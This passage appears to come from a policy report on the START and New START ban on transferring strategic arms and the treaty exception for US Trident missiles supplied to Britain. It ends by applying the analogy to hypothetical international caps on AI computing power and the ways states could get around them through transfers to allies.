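The two navies ran this arrangement together. *US, UK Commemorate Strategic Partnership Milestone* (Thompson, 2024) reports that they set up their Joint Steering Task Group in 1963 under the Polaris Sales Agreement, and that it held its 200th meeting at Kings Bay in December 2023. The group therefore met more than three times a year on average. This regular contact helps to explain why American negotiators preferred the phrase "pattern of cooperation" to a list of contracts.

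### Counting missiles from a shared pool

The missiles in the pool were interchangeable, which made them hard to track. START required each party to report a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, only for mobile ICBMs. A country could hide these more easily than other missiles, and the treaty limited how many it could keep in reserve. Trident II had no such identifier. Moscow could therefore learn from a notice that sixteen missiles had gone to Britain, but not which sixteen, or whether any had been there before.

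Moscow could try to use the notices to keep a running total of the missiles in British hands, subtracting those that came back from those that left. Unless it learned of British test launches some other way, this total would have been too high by one for every missile fired. If Britain had received 48 missiles, sent back ten and fired two, Moscow would have counted 38 in British hands when there were only 36.

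Inspections helped only a little. Russian inspectors could visit Kings Bay to check the data the United States had declared. In June 2000 the Americans showed them how to tell a stored Trident I from a Trident II by the way each missile fitted its liner or loading tube. A later statement published by the U.S. Department of Defense set out how inspectors would use this method at Kings Bay. They could confirm a missile's type this way, but they could not tell a Trident II bound for Scotland from one bound for an American submarine.

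Inspectors had no access to British submarines. The U.S. State Department's *START Negotiations and Trident* (1988), a secret briefing paper written three years before the treaty, explains that inspections would take place only on American territory, and that even there Soviet inspectors would not board British submarines using American facilities. A British submarine could thus load its missiles at a base that was open to inspection and leave without an inspector looking into its tubes.

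These gaps did little damage because START counted launchers. Russia could check American submarines against the ceiling by counting their tubes, without knowing where each missile in the pool had been. It could also work out the maximum size of the British force by counting submarines. Britain stored its spare missiles in Georgia, so it could hold at most 64 itself, one for each tube.

A limit on the total number of missiles would have been much harder to check. The two sides would have had to decide whether a missile in Georgia counted toward the American total or Britain's share, and then find a way to prove it.

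### How large the exception was

Britain had four Trident submarines with 16 tubes each. At eight warheads per missile, they could carry 512 warheads, about 8.5 percent of the 6,000 that START allowed each side. Their 64 tubes equalled 4 percent of the 1,600 delivery vehicles it allowed. If the submarines had been American, START would have counted all 512 warheads, even with one submarine in dock and another half empty.

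Britain could in theory have had more warheads, because START's limit on warheads per missile did not apply to it. FAS puts the missile's technical maximum at twelve warheads, which would have given Britain 768, far more than it actually had.

Britain's 1998 Strategic Defence Review cut the number of missiles the country would take from 65 to 58, according to FAS. It also limited patrols to one submarine at a time, carrying 48 warheads. The government put its stock at fewer than 200 "operationally available" warheads. In July 2005 it confirmed to Parliament that the submarine on patrol still carried 48.

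With 58 missiles, Britain could not fill all 64 tubes on its submarines. FAS infers that Britain planned to arm three submarines, which takes 48 missiles, and to keep ten for spares and tests. At an average of three warheads per missile, those three submarines would need only 144 warheads. Some missiles probably carried a single warhead, because Britain also gave the patrolling submarine the "sub-strategic" role of carrying out a limited strike.

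By about 2010, the operational ceiling had fallen to fewer than 160 warheads, with no more than 225 in the whole stockpile, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute.

| Measure of the British force | Warheads | Share of START's 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve warheads on each of 64 missiles | 768 | 12.8% |
| Eight warheads on each of 64 missiles | 512 | 8.5% |
| 96 warheads on each of four submarines, an earlier British limit | 384 | 6.4% |
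| Operationally available after the 1998 review | Fewer than 200 | At most 3.3% |
| Operationally available by about 2010 | Fewer than 160 | At most 2.7% |
| On the one submarine at sea | 48 | 0.8% |

The operational figures are the best guide to what Britain could have used, but they are not quite comparable with START's, because the treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each missile and would not have fully reflected how few Britain loaded. A party could declare fewer warheads on some missiles, but for a missile like Trident II it could lower the original number by at most four. Even with that reduction, the four submarines would have counted as 256 warheads, more than Britain's entire stockpile in 2010.

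The 6,000-warhead ceiling was generous because of the discount for bombers with nuclear cruise missiles. If the United States had used the discount in full on all 150 bombers it covered, it could have had 1,500 warheads that START did not count. That is more than seven times Britain's operational stock after 1998 and nearly three times the 512 warheads that Britain could have carried.

### The Russian complaint about test launches

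Russia eventually made a formal public complaint about British Trident, but it concerned flight tests. On 7 August 2010, eight months after START had expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry published a long list of alleged American violations of arms control agreements. According to The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, one item accused the United States of refusing to hand over data from Trident II launches by claiming that the missiles belonged to Britain.

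The data was telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends during a test to show how it is performing. START required the parties to exchange recordings of these signals, which could help the other side work out how many re-entry vehicles a missile had released or simulated releasing.

The complaint raised a real question about who carried out a British test. Britain drew its missiles from an American pool, Americans serviced them, and the launches could take place near an American range. HMS Vanguard fired a Trident II off Florida on 10 October 2005, and that missile may already have been to sea on an American submarine. It would therefore have been hard for the United States to justify withholding the data by saying that the missile was British.

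Washington had a better argument in the treaty's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, which required "the Party conducting the flight test" to provide recordings. When a British crew fired a missile from a British submarine, Britain conducted the test, and Britain was not a party to the treaty. Russia could have replied that American help with tracking made it a joint test, but in July 1990 Moscow had declared itself satisfied with an American statement that START did not regulate such help. The American position was therefore stronger, at least for launches from British submarines.

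Washington did not discuss any of this in public. The Moscow Times' *Russia Accuses U.S. of Loose Arms Control* quoted a State Department spokeswoman as saying, "We have met our obligations under START."

The timing suggests that Russia was partly answering American criticism, since the State Department had published its own report on Russian compliance ten days earlier. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, the planned replacement for the expired treaty, was meanwhile trying to reassure the Senate. In The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* (2010), she said the two sides had settled the most important compliance problems before the New START talks began. Some American complaints were still open when START expired. Both governments therefore had old disputes to cite, and Russia had a reason to make its list long.

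Press accounts of the list mention no complaint about the number of missiles that Britain received. None of the compliance commission's first eleven joint statements, from 1991 to 1993, concerned British Trident. They covered such matters as parking sites for rail-mobile missiles and the holes that marked a missile as a training model. These statements are limited evidence, however, because most of them date from before the first British patrol, and because they recorded agreements and so would not show a complaint that led to none.

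Moscow never carried out its 1991 threat to withdraw over American cooperation with Britain. The treaty ran its full fifteen years.

### What kept the exception small

The exception did not noticeably weaken START's limits before 2009. It did not let the United States deploy more missiles or warheads of its own. It added British warheads that Russia had to take into account, but after 1998 these amounted to about 3 percent of the number the treaty allowed the United States.

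Zubenko's study for the PIR Center in Moscow, *Beyond the Bilateral* (2025), concludes that the British and French arsenals were too limited to alter the strategic balance directly, and that the Soviet Union took both into account when it worked out its ceilings with the United States in SALT II and START. If it did, Moscow had already allowed for a British force when it accepted the 6,000 limit. This fits Shevardnadze's position in 1990, when only transfers beyond Trident II still worried him.

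While START was in force, Britain did not modernise its strategic forces beyond Trident, as Kanter had predicted, so nobody had to decide whether the exception covered cruise missiles for British bombers.

Most of the restraint came from Britain. Its Polaris fleet had four submarines with 16 missiles each, as Zubenko notes, and the Trident fleet had the same number of submarines and tubes. Britain chose that size for its own reasons, before START existed. The government also didn't present its later cuts as required by the treaty. In June 1991 John Major told Parliament that the reductions planned under START "would not reduce our strategic needs", according to Hansard. Seven years later, a British defence review cut the number of warheads on patrol to 48.

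START may have indirectly made it easier for Britain to manage with fewer warheads, because it reduced the Russian force that Britain wanted to deter. The ABM Treaty also made this easier, because it still limited the defences that British warheads would have to get through. Moscow could have quoted Hurd's assurance of a "minimum" force if Britain had deployed more warheads, though a British government could have doubled the number on each submarine and still called the force a minimum one.

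The treaty would not have prevented Britain from taking the seven missiles it gave up in 1998 and putting eight warheads on every missile it deployed. The United States would have had to report the extra missiles within 48 hours of handing them over, but neither government would have had to report the extra warheads.

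## New START and after, 2009 to 2026

In spring 2009, the United States and Russia began negotiating a replacement for START, which was due to expire on 5 December. They signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It kept the transfer ban and the exception for existing patterns of cooperation, with one change of wording that Russia had requested. Since New START expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty between the two countries has prohibited either of them from supplying strategic missiles to others.

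### A ban that Russia called redundant

The best public record of how the negotiators drafted the clause is a leaked American cable, U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-VI)* (2009), which WikiLeaks released. Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, notes that the American records of these talks officially remain classified. The cable gives only the American account of the meeting but reports the Russian arguments at some length.

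On 29 October 2009 a working group on the treaty's text met at the American mission in Geneva. The American draft put the transfer ban and the promise not to take on conflicting obligations in one article. A Russian negotiator, Koshelev, asked why the ban was necessary, since both countries had already promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to transfer nuclear weapons. Russia would accept the ban if the Americans wanted it, but he considered it redundant.

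Ambassador Ries, who headed the American team, answered that a prohibition wise enough for START belonged in its successor, even if nobody had ever broken it. Koshelev objected that START had contained no such ban. Ries told him that it came from the First Agreed Statement. Koshelev's mistake was understandable, because in 1991 the ban was in an annex, not the treaty's main text.

Ries also said, correctly, that the ban went further than the NPT. The NPT forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, meaning warheads and bombs, but it does not cover missiles without warheads, which the United States supplies to Britain. Koshelev himself mentioned Ukraine, which illustrates the difference. It had no nuclear weapons but still had strategic offensive arms, and Ukrainian officials had told him that they were entitled to keep the arms because nothing limited them.

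Ries also argued that the ban was still relevant because it still had an important exception. This argument was odd, since without a ban the United States would have needed no exception to supply Britain. But the ban also applied to Russia, which had no exception to use. An explicit exception also protected Britain better than silence, because the new treaty would still forbid obligations that conflicted with it.

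### From "third States" to "third parties"

Koshelev then asked the Americans to replace "third States" with "third Parties" in the ban. He said the new term would include international organisations such as the United Nations and would make clear that Russia would never transfer strategic arms to Osama bin Laden. Ries called these examples somewhat farfetched. The change was also not needed to rule out transfers to bin Laden, because UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, already forbade all countries to help non-state actors acquire nuclear weapons or the means of delivering them.

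A retired Russian admiral, Kuznetsov, gave a more serious reason. He said that NATO's armed forces were drawn from its members and that American nuclear weapons protected those members. He asked whether the United States intended to transfer nuclear weapons to NATO. Ries replied that the United States had no pattern of cooperation except the one with Britain.

The background to Kuznetsov's question was a US proposal in the early 1960s for a fleet of ships armed with Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. If the fleet had belonged to NATO itself, a ban on transfers to "third States" might not have covered it. But the allies had abandoned the idea more than forty years earlier, so Russia was closing a loophole that nobody was trying to use.

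An American delegate named Dean, who seems to have been a lawyer, noticed that under the Russian wording the ban would apply to any recipient, while the exception would still apply only to cooperation with a state. The United States could therefore never use the exception to justify a transfer to an organisation.

Dean wanted time to study the effect on current practice, and the British force gave him a reason for caution. Britain assigned its Polaris submarines to NATO under the Nassau agreement of 1962, and its Trident submarines later replaced them in that role. Russia could have argued that American missiles for these submarines went partly to NATO, and that the exception did not cover transfers to NATO. The argument would have been weak, because Britain kept the missiles and only its prime minister could authorise their use.

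The Russians did not make this argument. Koshelev conceded that the new word would not affect existing patterns of cooperation and said the article was meant to protect them from disruption. Kuznetsov said Russia did not object to the pattern of cooperation with Britain. In 1990 Shevardnadze had worried about "everything else" that Britain might receive, but by 2009 the Russian delegation disputed only the word "States".

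### Article XIII as signed

The clause became Article XIII of New START, which James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. It has four sentences:

1. Neither party may take on international obligations or undertakings that conflict with the treaty.
2. The parties may not transfer strategic offensive arms covered by the treaty to "third parties".
3. They must consult in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's compliance body, to resolve any ambiguities.
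4. "This provision" does not apply to patterns of cooperation, including obligations, that existed at signature between a party and "a third State".

| | START, 1991 | New START, 2010 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the ban | An annex | The main text | None in law, since the annex was equally binding |
| Forbidden recipients | "third States" | "third parties" | The ban also covers organisations and armed groups |
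| Arms covered | Those "subject to the limitations of the Treaty" | Those "subject to this Treaty" | Probably none |
| Location of the exception | The article and the annex | The article only | Probably none |
| Partners in the exception | "a third State" | "a third State" | No change, so the exception is now narrower than the ban |
| Date by which a pattern had to exist | 31 July 1991 | 8 April 2010 | Cooperation begun between these dates also qualifies |
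| Where the parties consult | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Bilateral Consultative Commission | A new body with a similar role |

The signed text uses the word Russia wanted, but with a small "p", which avoids confusion with the two "Parties" to the treaty. The United States got everything else it had asked for in this article, including a ban that Russia had thought unnecessary and an exception that kept the 1991 wording.

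The new date helped Britain more than any change of wording did. In December 2006 Tony Blair and George W. Bush had exchanged letters on extending Trident II's service life and on British participation in any programme to replace it. By 2010 the two navies were also designing a common missile compartment for their next submarines. The pattern of cooperation that existed when the parties signed New START therefore already included the prospect of a successor to Trident II, whereas under START Moscow could have argued that a successor would alter the pattern of 1991.

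### The American reading

The Obama administration's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explained Article XIII to the Senate. According to the analysis, the only American pattern of cooperation was with Britain, and Russia had acknowledged that pattern during the negotiations. The analysis kept the American view of 1991 that the pattern meant maintaining the British deterrent, regardless of the weapon or contract involved.

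The administration also told senators that Russia understood the pattern "as it was described during the START Treaty negotiations". This left some doubt, because the Soviet statement of 1991 had described the pattern only as supplying Trident II. The commentary restates only the American version. The leaked cable confirms that Russia accepted the pattern but records no Russian definition of it.

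New START had no counterpart to the Soviet warning of 1991 that changes to the pattern of cooperation could lead to withdrawal, or to Hurd's assurance about a "minimum" British force. The three unilateral statements that accompanied the treaty dealt with missile defence and the retired Trident I missile, not Britain. Russia could still withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, with three months' notice instead of six.

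The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The parties had applied some articles provisionally from signature, but the commentary does not list Article XIII among them. The transfer ban was therefore not in force for the fourteen months after START expired. Neither country seems to have started supplying strategic arms to another country during that time.

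### How New START counted a missile for Britain

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. It again set no limit on missiles in storage, so its numerical limits did not cover the pool at Kings Bay from which Britain drew its Tridents.

But New START no longer counted an empty submarine tube as a full missile. Taking a missile out of its tube now made both "non-deployed", and the United States had to report the change within five days. If it gave Britain a Trident II from an American submarine, its count of deployed missiles fell by one. Putting the missile into storage would have had the same effect, so the United States gained nothing by choosing Britain. The empty tube still counted toward the limit of 800.

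New START also made SLBMs easier to track by requiring a unique identifier for each one, which START had required only for mobile ICBMs. Russia could distinguish one American Trident II from another, but it still had no right to look for them on British submarines.

New START also made disputes about British test launches less likely. It required the two sides to exchange flight data on an equal number of launches, which they had to agree on, up to five a year each. Russia could therefore no longer claim a right to the data from every test.

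### Suspension in 2023

In February 2021 the two governments extended New START to 5 February 2026, the latest date the treaty allowed. They did not change the text, so the exception still covered only patterns of cooperation that had existed in April 2010.

Third states affected how the treaty worked in a way that Article XIII did not address. In August 2022 Russia stopped admitting American inspectors. It complained that American allies had closed their airspace to Russian inspection flights and that transit countries had tightened their visa rules, while American inspectors faced no such obstacles. On 3 February 2023 the NATO allies declared that Russia was failing to meet its treaty obligations.

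Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said that before discussing a return, Russia needed to know how to account for the strategic arsenals of France and Britain, which he called part of NATO's "combined offensive capabilities". He did not accuse the United States of breaking Article XIII by supplying Britain. Russia's later list of alleged American breaches included missile defence, the conversion of American launchers and Western help for Ukrainian strikes on Russian strategic sites. The list was explicitly incomplete, but Russia would probably have included an illegal transfer of missiles if it believed one had taken place.

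The two governments disagreed about whether the transfer ban was still in force. New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. Russia justified its suspension of the treaty by accusing the United States of a material breach, a serious violation that can entitle the other party to suspend a treaty. The United States replied in June 2023 that the suspension was "legally invalid" and that Russia remained bound, which in the American view meant that Russia still could not transfer its missiles to others. Russia promised to observe the treaty's central limits until it expired, but those limits covered only the number of weapons, not transfers.

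As one of its countermeasures, the United States stopped notifying Russia on 1 June 2023 of changes in the status and location of its missiles, so Russia lost a way to track Tridents in the American stock.

### What limits transfers since February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but Washington did not accept. The offer did not mention transfers or basing, so Article XIII would have lapsed even if Washington had accepted.

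The day after the treaty expired, both governments made statements at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Russia said it considered the parties free of "any legal or political obligations" under the treaty. The American representative, Thomas DiNanno, confirmed that the treaty and its limits had expired. Neither mentioned the transfer ban. That ban and its exception ended with the treaty, as did the ban on basing strategic arms abroad. Without the transfer ban, the United States no longer needs the exception to supply Britain.

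Some other rules still restrict transfers, but none replaces Article XIII:

- The NPT forbids both countries to give nuclear weapons to anyone, including Britain, but does not cover missiles without warheads.
- Resolution 1540 forbids them to help non-state actors acquire nuclear weapons or missiles to deliver them. It does not prevent sales to governments.
- Other Security Council resolutions prohibit supplying ballistic missiles to North Korea.
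- Both countries belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group whose members have agreed to a strong presumption against exporting large missiles. Its guidelines are not legally binding and allow exceptions.

New START no longer bars the United States from selling Trident II to Germany, which would have been a clear violation a year earlier. Such a sale is unlikely, but the gap between treaties could matter if the United States and Russia negotiate again. Article XIII protected patterns of cooperation that existed "at the time of signature". If a new treaty copied this phrase, it would also protect any supply relationship that either country had started since February 2026. Russia would have to object before signing or ask for an earlier cutoff date.

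DiNanno accused Moscow of helping China develop weapons-grade material for its growing nuclear arsenal. Article XIII would not have prevented such help even if it had still been in force, because it banned transfers of finished missiles, launchers and bombers and did not mention nuclear material.

In the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Such a vague promise was unlikely to settle which missiles either country could sell. By August there was little sign of talks. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and quoted a source who said no dialogue was under way.

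### British forces and American supply since 2010

Britain at first continued to reduce its force. In 2010 it decided that each submarine on patrol would carry 40 warheads instead of 48, on no more than eight operational missiles. It also decided to cut its total stockpile from at most 225 warheads to at most 180 by the mid-2020s. In March 2021 the government replaced the 180-warhead limit with one of 260 and stopped publishing figures for operational warheads and for the missiles and warheads on patrol.

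The new ceiling was 44 percent above the old target and 16 percent above the earlier ceiling of 225. The government cited changes in the security environment, including technological threats, and the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, pointed to Russian investment in missile defence. John Major's 1991 conditions for a British contribution to arms control had also included missile defences.

American supply to Britain has become more permanent. In 2014 the two governments extended for ten years the part of the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement that allows transfers of nuclear materials and equipment. In 2024 they amended the agreement again to remove the expiry date. Britain still uses the Trident II missile. Its next four submarines, the Dreadnought class, are due to enter service in the early 2030s with the common missile compartment. Each will have twelve tubes, making 48 in total, compared with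 64 today. Britain can therefore have more warheads than before while deploying fewer missiles.

In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied aircraft train to carry American bombs. The bombs stay in American custody in peacetime. Soviet negotiators had feared in 1990 that cooperation with Britain would spread from submarines to aircraft, but they had a different kind of cooperation in mind. New START's transfer ban, which in the American view was still in force in June 2025, did not cover the F-35A because it is a short-range fighter and not a heavy bomber.

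In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent, and set up a joint steering group. The arrangement involved no transfer of missiles, but it gave Moscow a new reason to treat the two arsenals as connected.

### Russia's case for counting Britain and France

Russia wants Britain and France in any multilateral talks on nuclear arms. At the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, it called their participation fundamentally important because they are American military allies in NATO, which has declared itself a "nuclear alliance". In October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia and the United States could not leave the British and French arsenals out of their dialogue on strategic stability, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026).

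The simplest argument for this demand is that allied forces matter more after each round of cuts, as Gromyko warned in 1977. Britain's ceiling of 225 warheads in 2010 equalled just under 4 percent of the 6,000 that START allowed each side, but over 14 percent of New START's 1,550. Its present ceiling of 260 equals about 17 percent. These figures overstate the British share, because 260 is a limit on the whole stockpile while New START counted mainly deployed warheads, but they still show how the share grew as the treaty limits fell.

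A Russian senator, Alexei Meshkov, has added an argument about fairness. He says that the British and French arsenals grew while Russia and the United States were reducing theirs, according to a Russian state media report (Aleshin, 2026, *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии*). For Britain this is mostly wrong, because it made repeated cuts after the Cold War and raised the ceiling on its arsenal only in 2021, three years after Russia and the United States had completed the reductions required by New START. Meshkov is more accurate in saying that Britain is now modernising its nuclear forces.

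He wants future negotiators to add up the "overall Western potential". This would be difficult for Washington. Suppose a treaty gave Russia 1,550 warheads and the United States, Britain and France 1,550 between them. If Britain had 260 and France 300, about the figure France has given in the past, the United States could keep only 990. It would have to give up more than a third of its allowance for forces it does not command. France builds its own missiles, so ending American supplies would not reduce its force.

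Britain's case for staying out has changed little since the 1980s. Britain describes its deterrent as independent and as the minimum it needs, and its arsenal is far smaller than Russia's or the United States'. Russia can answer that a British warhead would do as much damage as an American one, and that its missile comes from a shared American stock. The small size of the British force is therefore a better argument for staying out than its independence.

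China uses the same argument about size to reject three-way talks on nuclear reductions. The United States rejects that argument and expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In Geneva, DiNanno called "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power" inappropriate and asked for Chinese participation, but did not respond in that statement to Russia's demand to count British and French weapons. Washington can reasonably treat China differently from Britain, because China's arsenal is several times larger and growing quickly.

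Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). According to Aleshin's report, Trump said the three countries had a special responsibility for reducing nuclear weapons. Two weeks later, Meshkov still called the demand to count the British and French arsenals right and fair.

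If Britain joined a treaty with a transfer ban worded like New START's, it would no longer be a third state. It would not need an exception to receive American Trident missiles, but they would count toward the treaty's limits.

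## Transfers to allies under a limit on AI computing power

A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the AI chips a state may hold or the computation it may use. No government has accepted such a ceiling, though researchers have drafted agreements that would limit AI computing, and the United States restricts the chips that other countries can get from it. If two rivals did agree on a cap, they would have to decide what each could send to its allies, as the START negotiators did with Trident. This would be harder with chips because a country can keep using a chip after selling it, whereas the United States could not fire a missile it had handed to Britain.

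### How a capped state could keep using its chips

AI developers train and run their models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which can be in another country. A state near its cap could therefore take chips off its count and still use them. It could sell them to an ally and rent them back, or its companies could keep ownership and put them in a data centre on allied soil. The companies could also rent chips that the ally had bought for itself and use them over a network. This remote access requires no transfer.

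Whether a state could use transfers to allies to get around the cap depends on how the treaty counts chips. If it counts the chips on a state's territory, those in a data centre abroad fall outside the cap. If it counts the chips that a state and its companies own, selling them removes them from the count. If it counts both, the state can still rent foreign-owned chips abroad. A cap on the computation a state uses would cover rented chips too, but inspectors would then need to know who was using each data centre, including those in countries that had not joined the treaty.

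About 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power was in the United States in 2025, and less than 5 percent was in the European Union, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Europe's large publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one American site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea, all American allies, had no large concentration of AI chips publicly known to be in operation.

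Ownership is similarly concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had a quarter of the total, equivalent to about five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a common unit. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

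These figures do not show who uses the chips or where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that provides them. It also notes that American companies often build data centres in other countries, so a chip with an American owner may be in Europe or Asia.

It is harder to establish where AI chips are than who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources, so governments could locate more. Still, a treaty that counted chips by territory would depend heavily on what each state declared.

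### American rules on chips sent abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of these controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". But they are national rules that limit what other countries receive, not what the United States holds.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that extended the controls to most of the world. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, while most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

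The rule put some allies in the middle tier, and they objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Trump administration preferred to promote exports. Its AI Action Plan supports "full-stack" exports to allies, in which American companies supply chips together with the software and models that run on them, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The Gulf states also made deals with Washington to secure chips. The Middle East Institute estimates that these states, which have cheap energy and plenty of capital, could account for 5 to 10 percent of new AI chip capacity worldwide. State-backed companies in the United Arab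 Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar own most of the large projects, according to Alexander's *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026).

Until recently, American controls on shipments did not cover renting computing power. On 26 June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Gottheimer complained that China was "simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

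A stronger measure took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around its restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

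"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its customers between sites. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

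The BIS rule also covers existing arrangements. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also began requiring a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that they would be diverted. It exempted data centres in those countries run by American-owned companies, as long as the exporter reports the shipments.

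The rule restricts China's use of chips abroad, but American companies can use as many foreign chips as they can get. China would be very unlikely to accept this in a treaty that capped both countries' computing power.

### What the draft agreements provide

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and supervise those using between 10²² and 10²⁴. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

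The draft caps the computing power used in individual training runs, but not a country's total computing power. It does not limit how many chips a country may hold, though the coalition's Executive Council could limit how many chips factories make each year. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), similarly limited the computing power that states could use to develop an AI system.

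MIRI's rules on transfers depend on who receives the goods:

- The coalition would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties.
- Sales of chip-making equipment between parties would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a country could build up its own chip industry and then leave.
- The coalition would normally refuse sales of AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement.
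- Parties could sell other advanced chips to outsiders only with the coalition's permission.

A party would have to announce each transfer of AI chips at least 14 days in advance and wait for approval from the coalition's technical body. Under START, when the United States transferred strategic arms to Britain, it only had to report the transfer afterwards.

The draft makes no exception for allies or existing supply relationships, though it allows exemptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An ally that wanted American chips would have to join, and its existing data centres would then come under monitoring. If it stayed out, it would keep the chips it had but probably could not replace them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so the ally's data centres would soon be out of date.

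Joining would not fully protect an ally's supply either. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. China could therefore block a shipment of American chips to Britain even if Britain had joined. In 1990 Washington refused to limit its cooperation with Britain to submarine missiles, although it expected the limit to make no practical difference. Washington would find a Chinese veto much harder to accept.

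Countries outside the agreement could still rent chips from its members. Scher and colleagues would allow this because the coalition would monitor those chips, but they add that it could ban such rentals if necessary. The draft also covers companies from member countries that train models on chips outside the coalition. Each party would have to stop everyone under its jurisdiction from exceeding the training limits, so an American company could not escape them by renting chips in a country that had not joined. Limits on how companies use chips address remote access better than limits on how many chips a country has.

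Other proposals have fewer provisions on outsiders. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found export controls on AI chips in only three, two of them by MIRI researchers. By their count, only the MIRI draft restricts outsiders' access to cloud computing, and that count is generous, because the draft makes such a ban optional. Six of the eight would track chip production, and seven would keep a register of chip locations. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not the commercial and sovereignty problems that would cause most disputes about allies.

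The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could prevent countries outside an agreement from developing superintelligence. This argument addresses countries that refuse to stop, but not a member that uses a friendly outsider to get more computing power for itself.

Scher and colleagues list the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Western export controls during the Cold War among their precedents for a ban on transfers. They do not list START's ban or its exception for allies. Comparing these with a compute cap therefore goes beyond the draft and requires imagining a treaty that limits how many chips each country has.

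### Two million chips, sold and rented back

Suppose a treaty limits a country called Norland and its rival to 10 million AI chips each. Each country's total includes all the chips that it and its companies own, wherever they are, and all the chips on its territory. All chips are equally fast, and Norland has reached its limit.

Norland sells 2 million chips to an ally that has not signed the treaty, and its count falls from 10 million to 8 million. It then rents the same chips back over a network. It can still use 10 million chips, but it now has room under the cap to buy 2 million new ones. If it buys them, it can use 12 million chips, 10 million owned and 2 million rented, which is 20 percent more than the treaty was meant to allow. If it repeats these steps, it can use 14 million.

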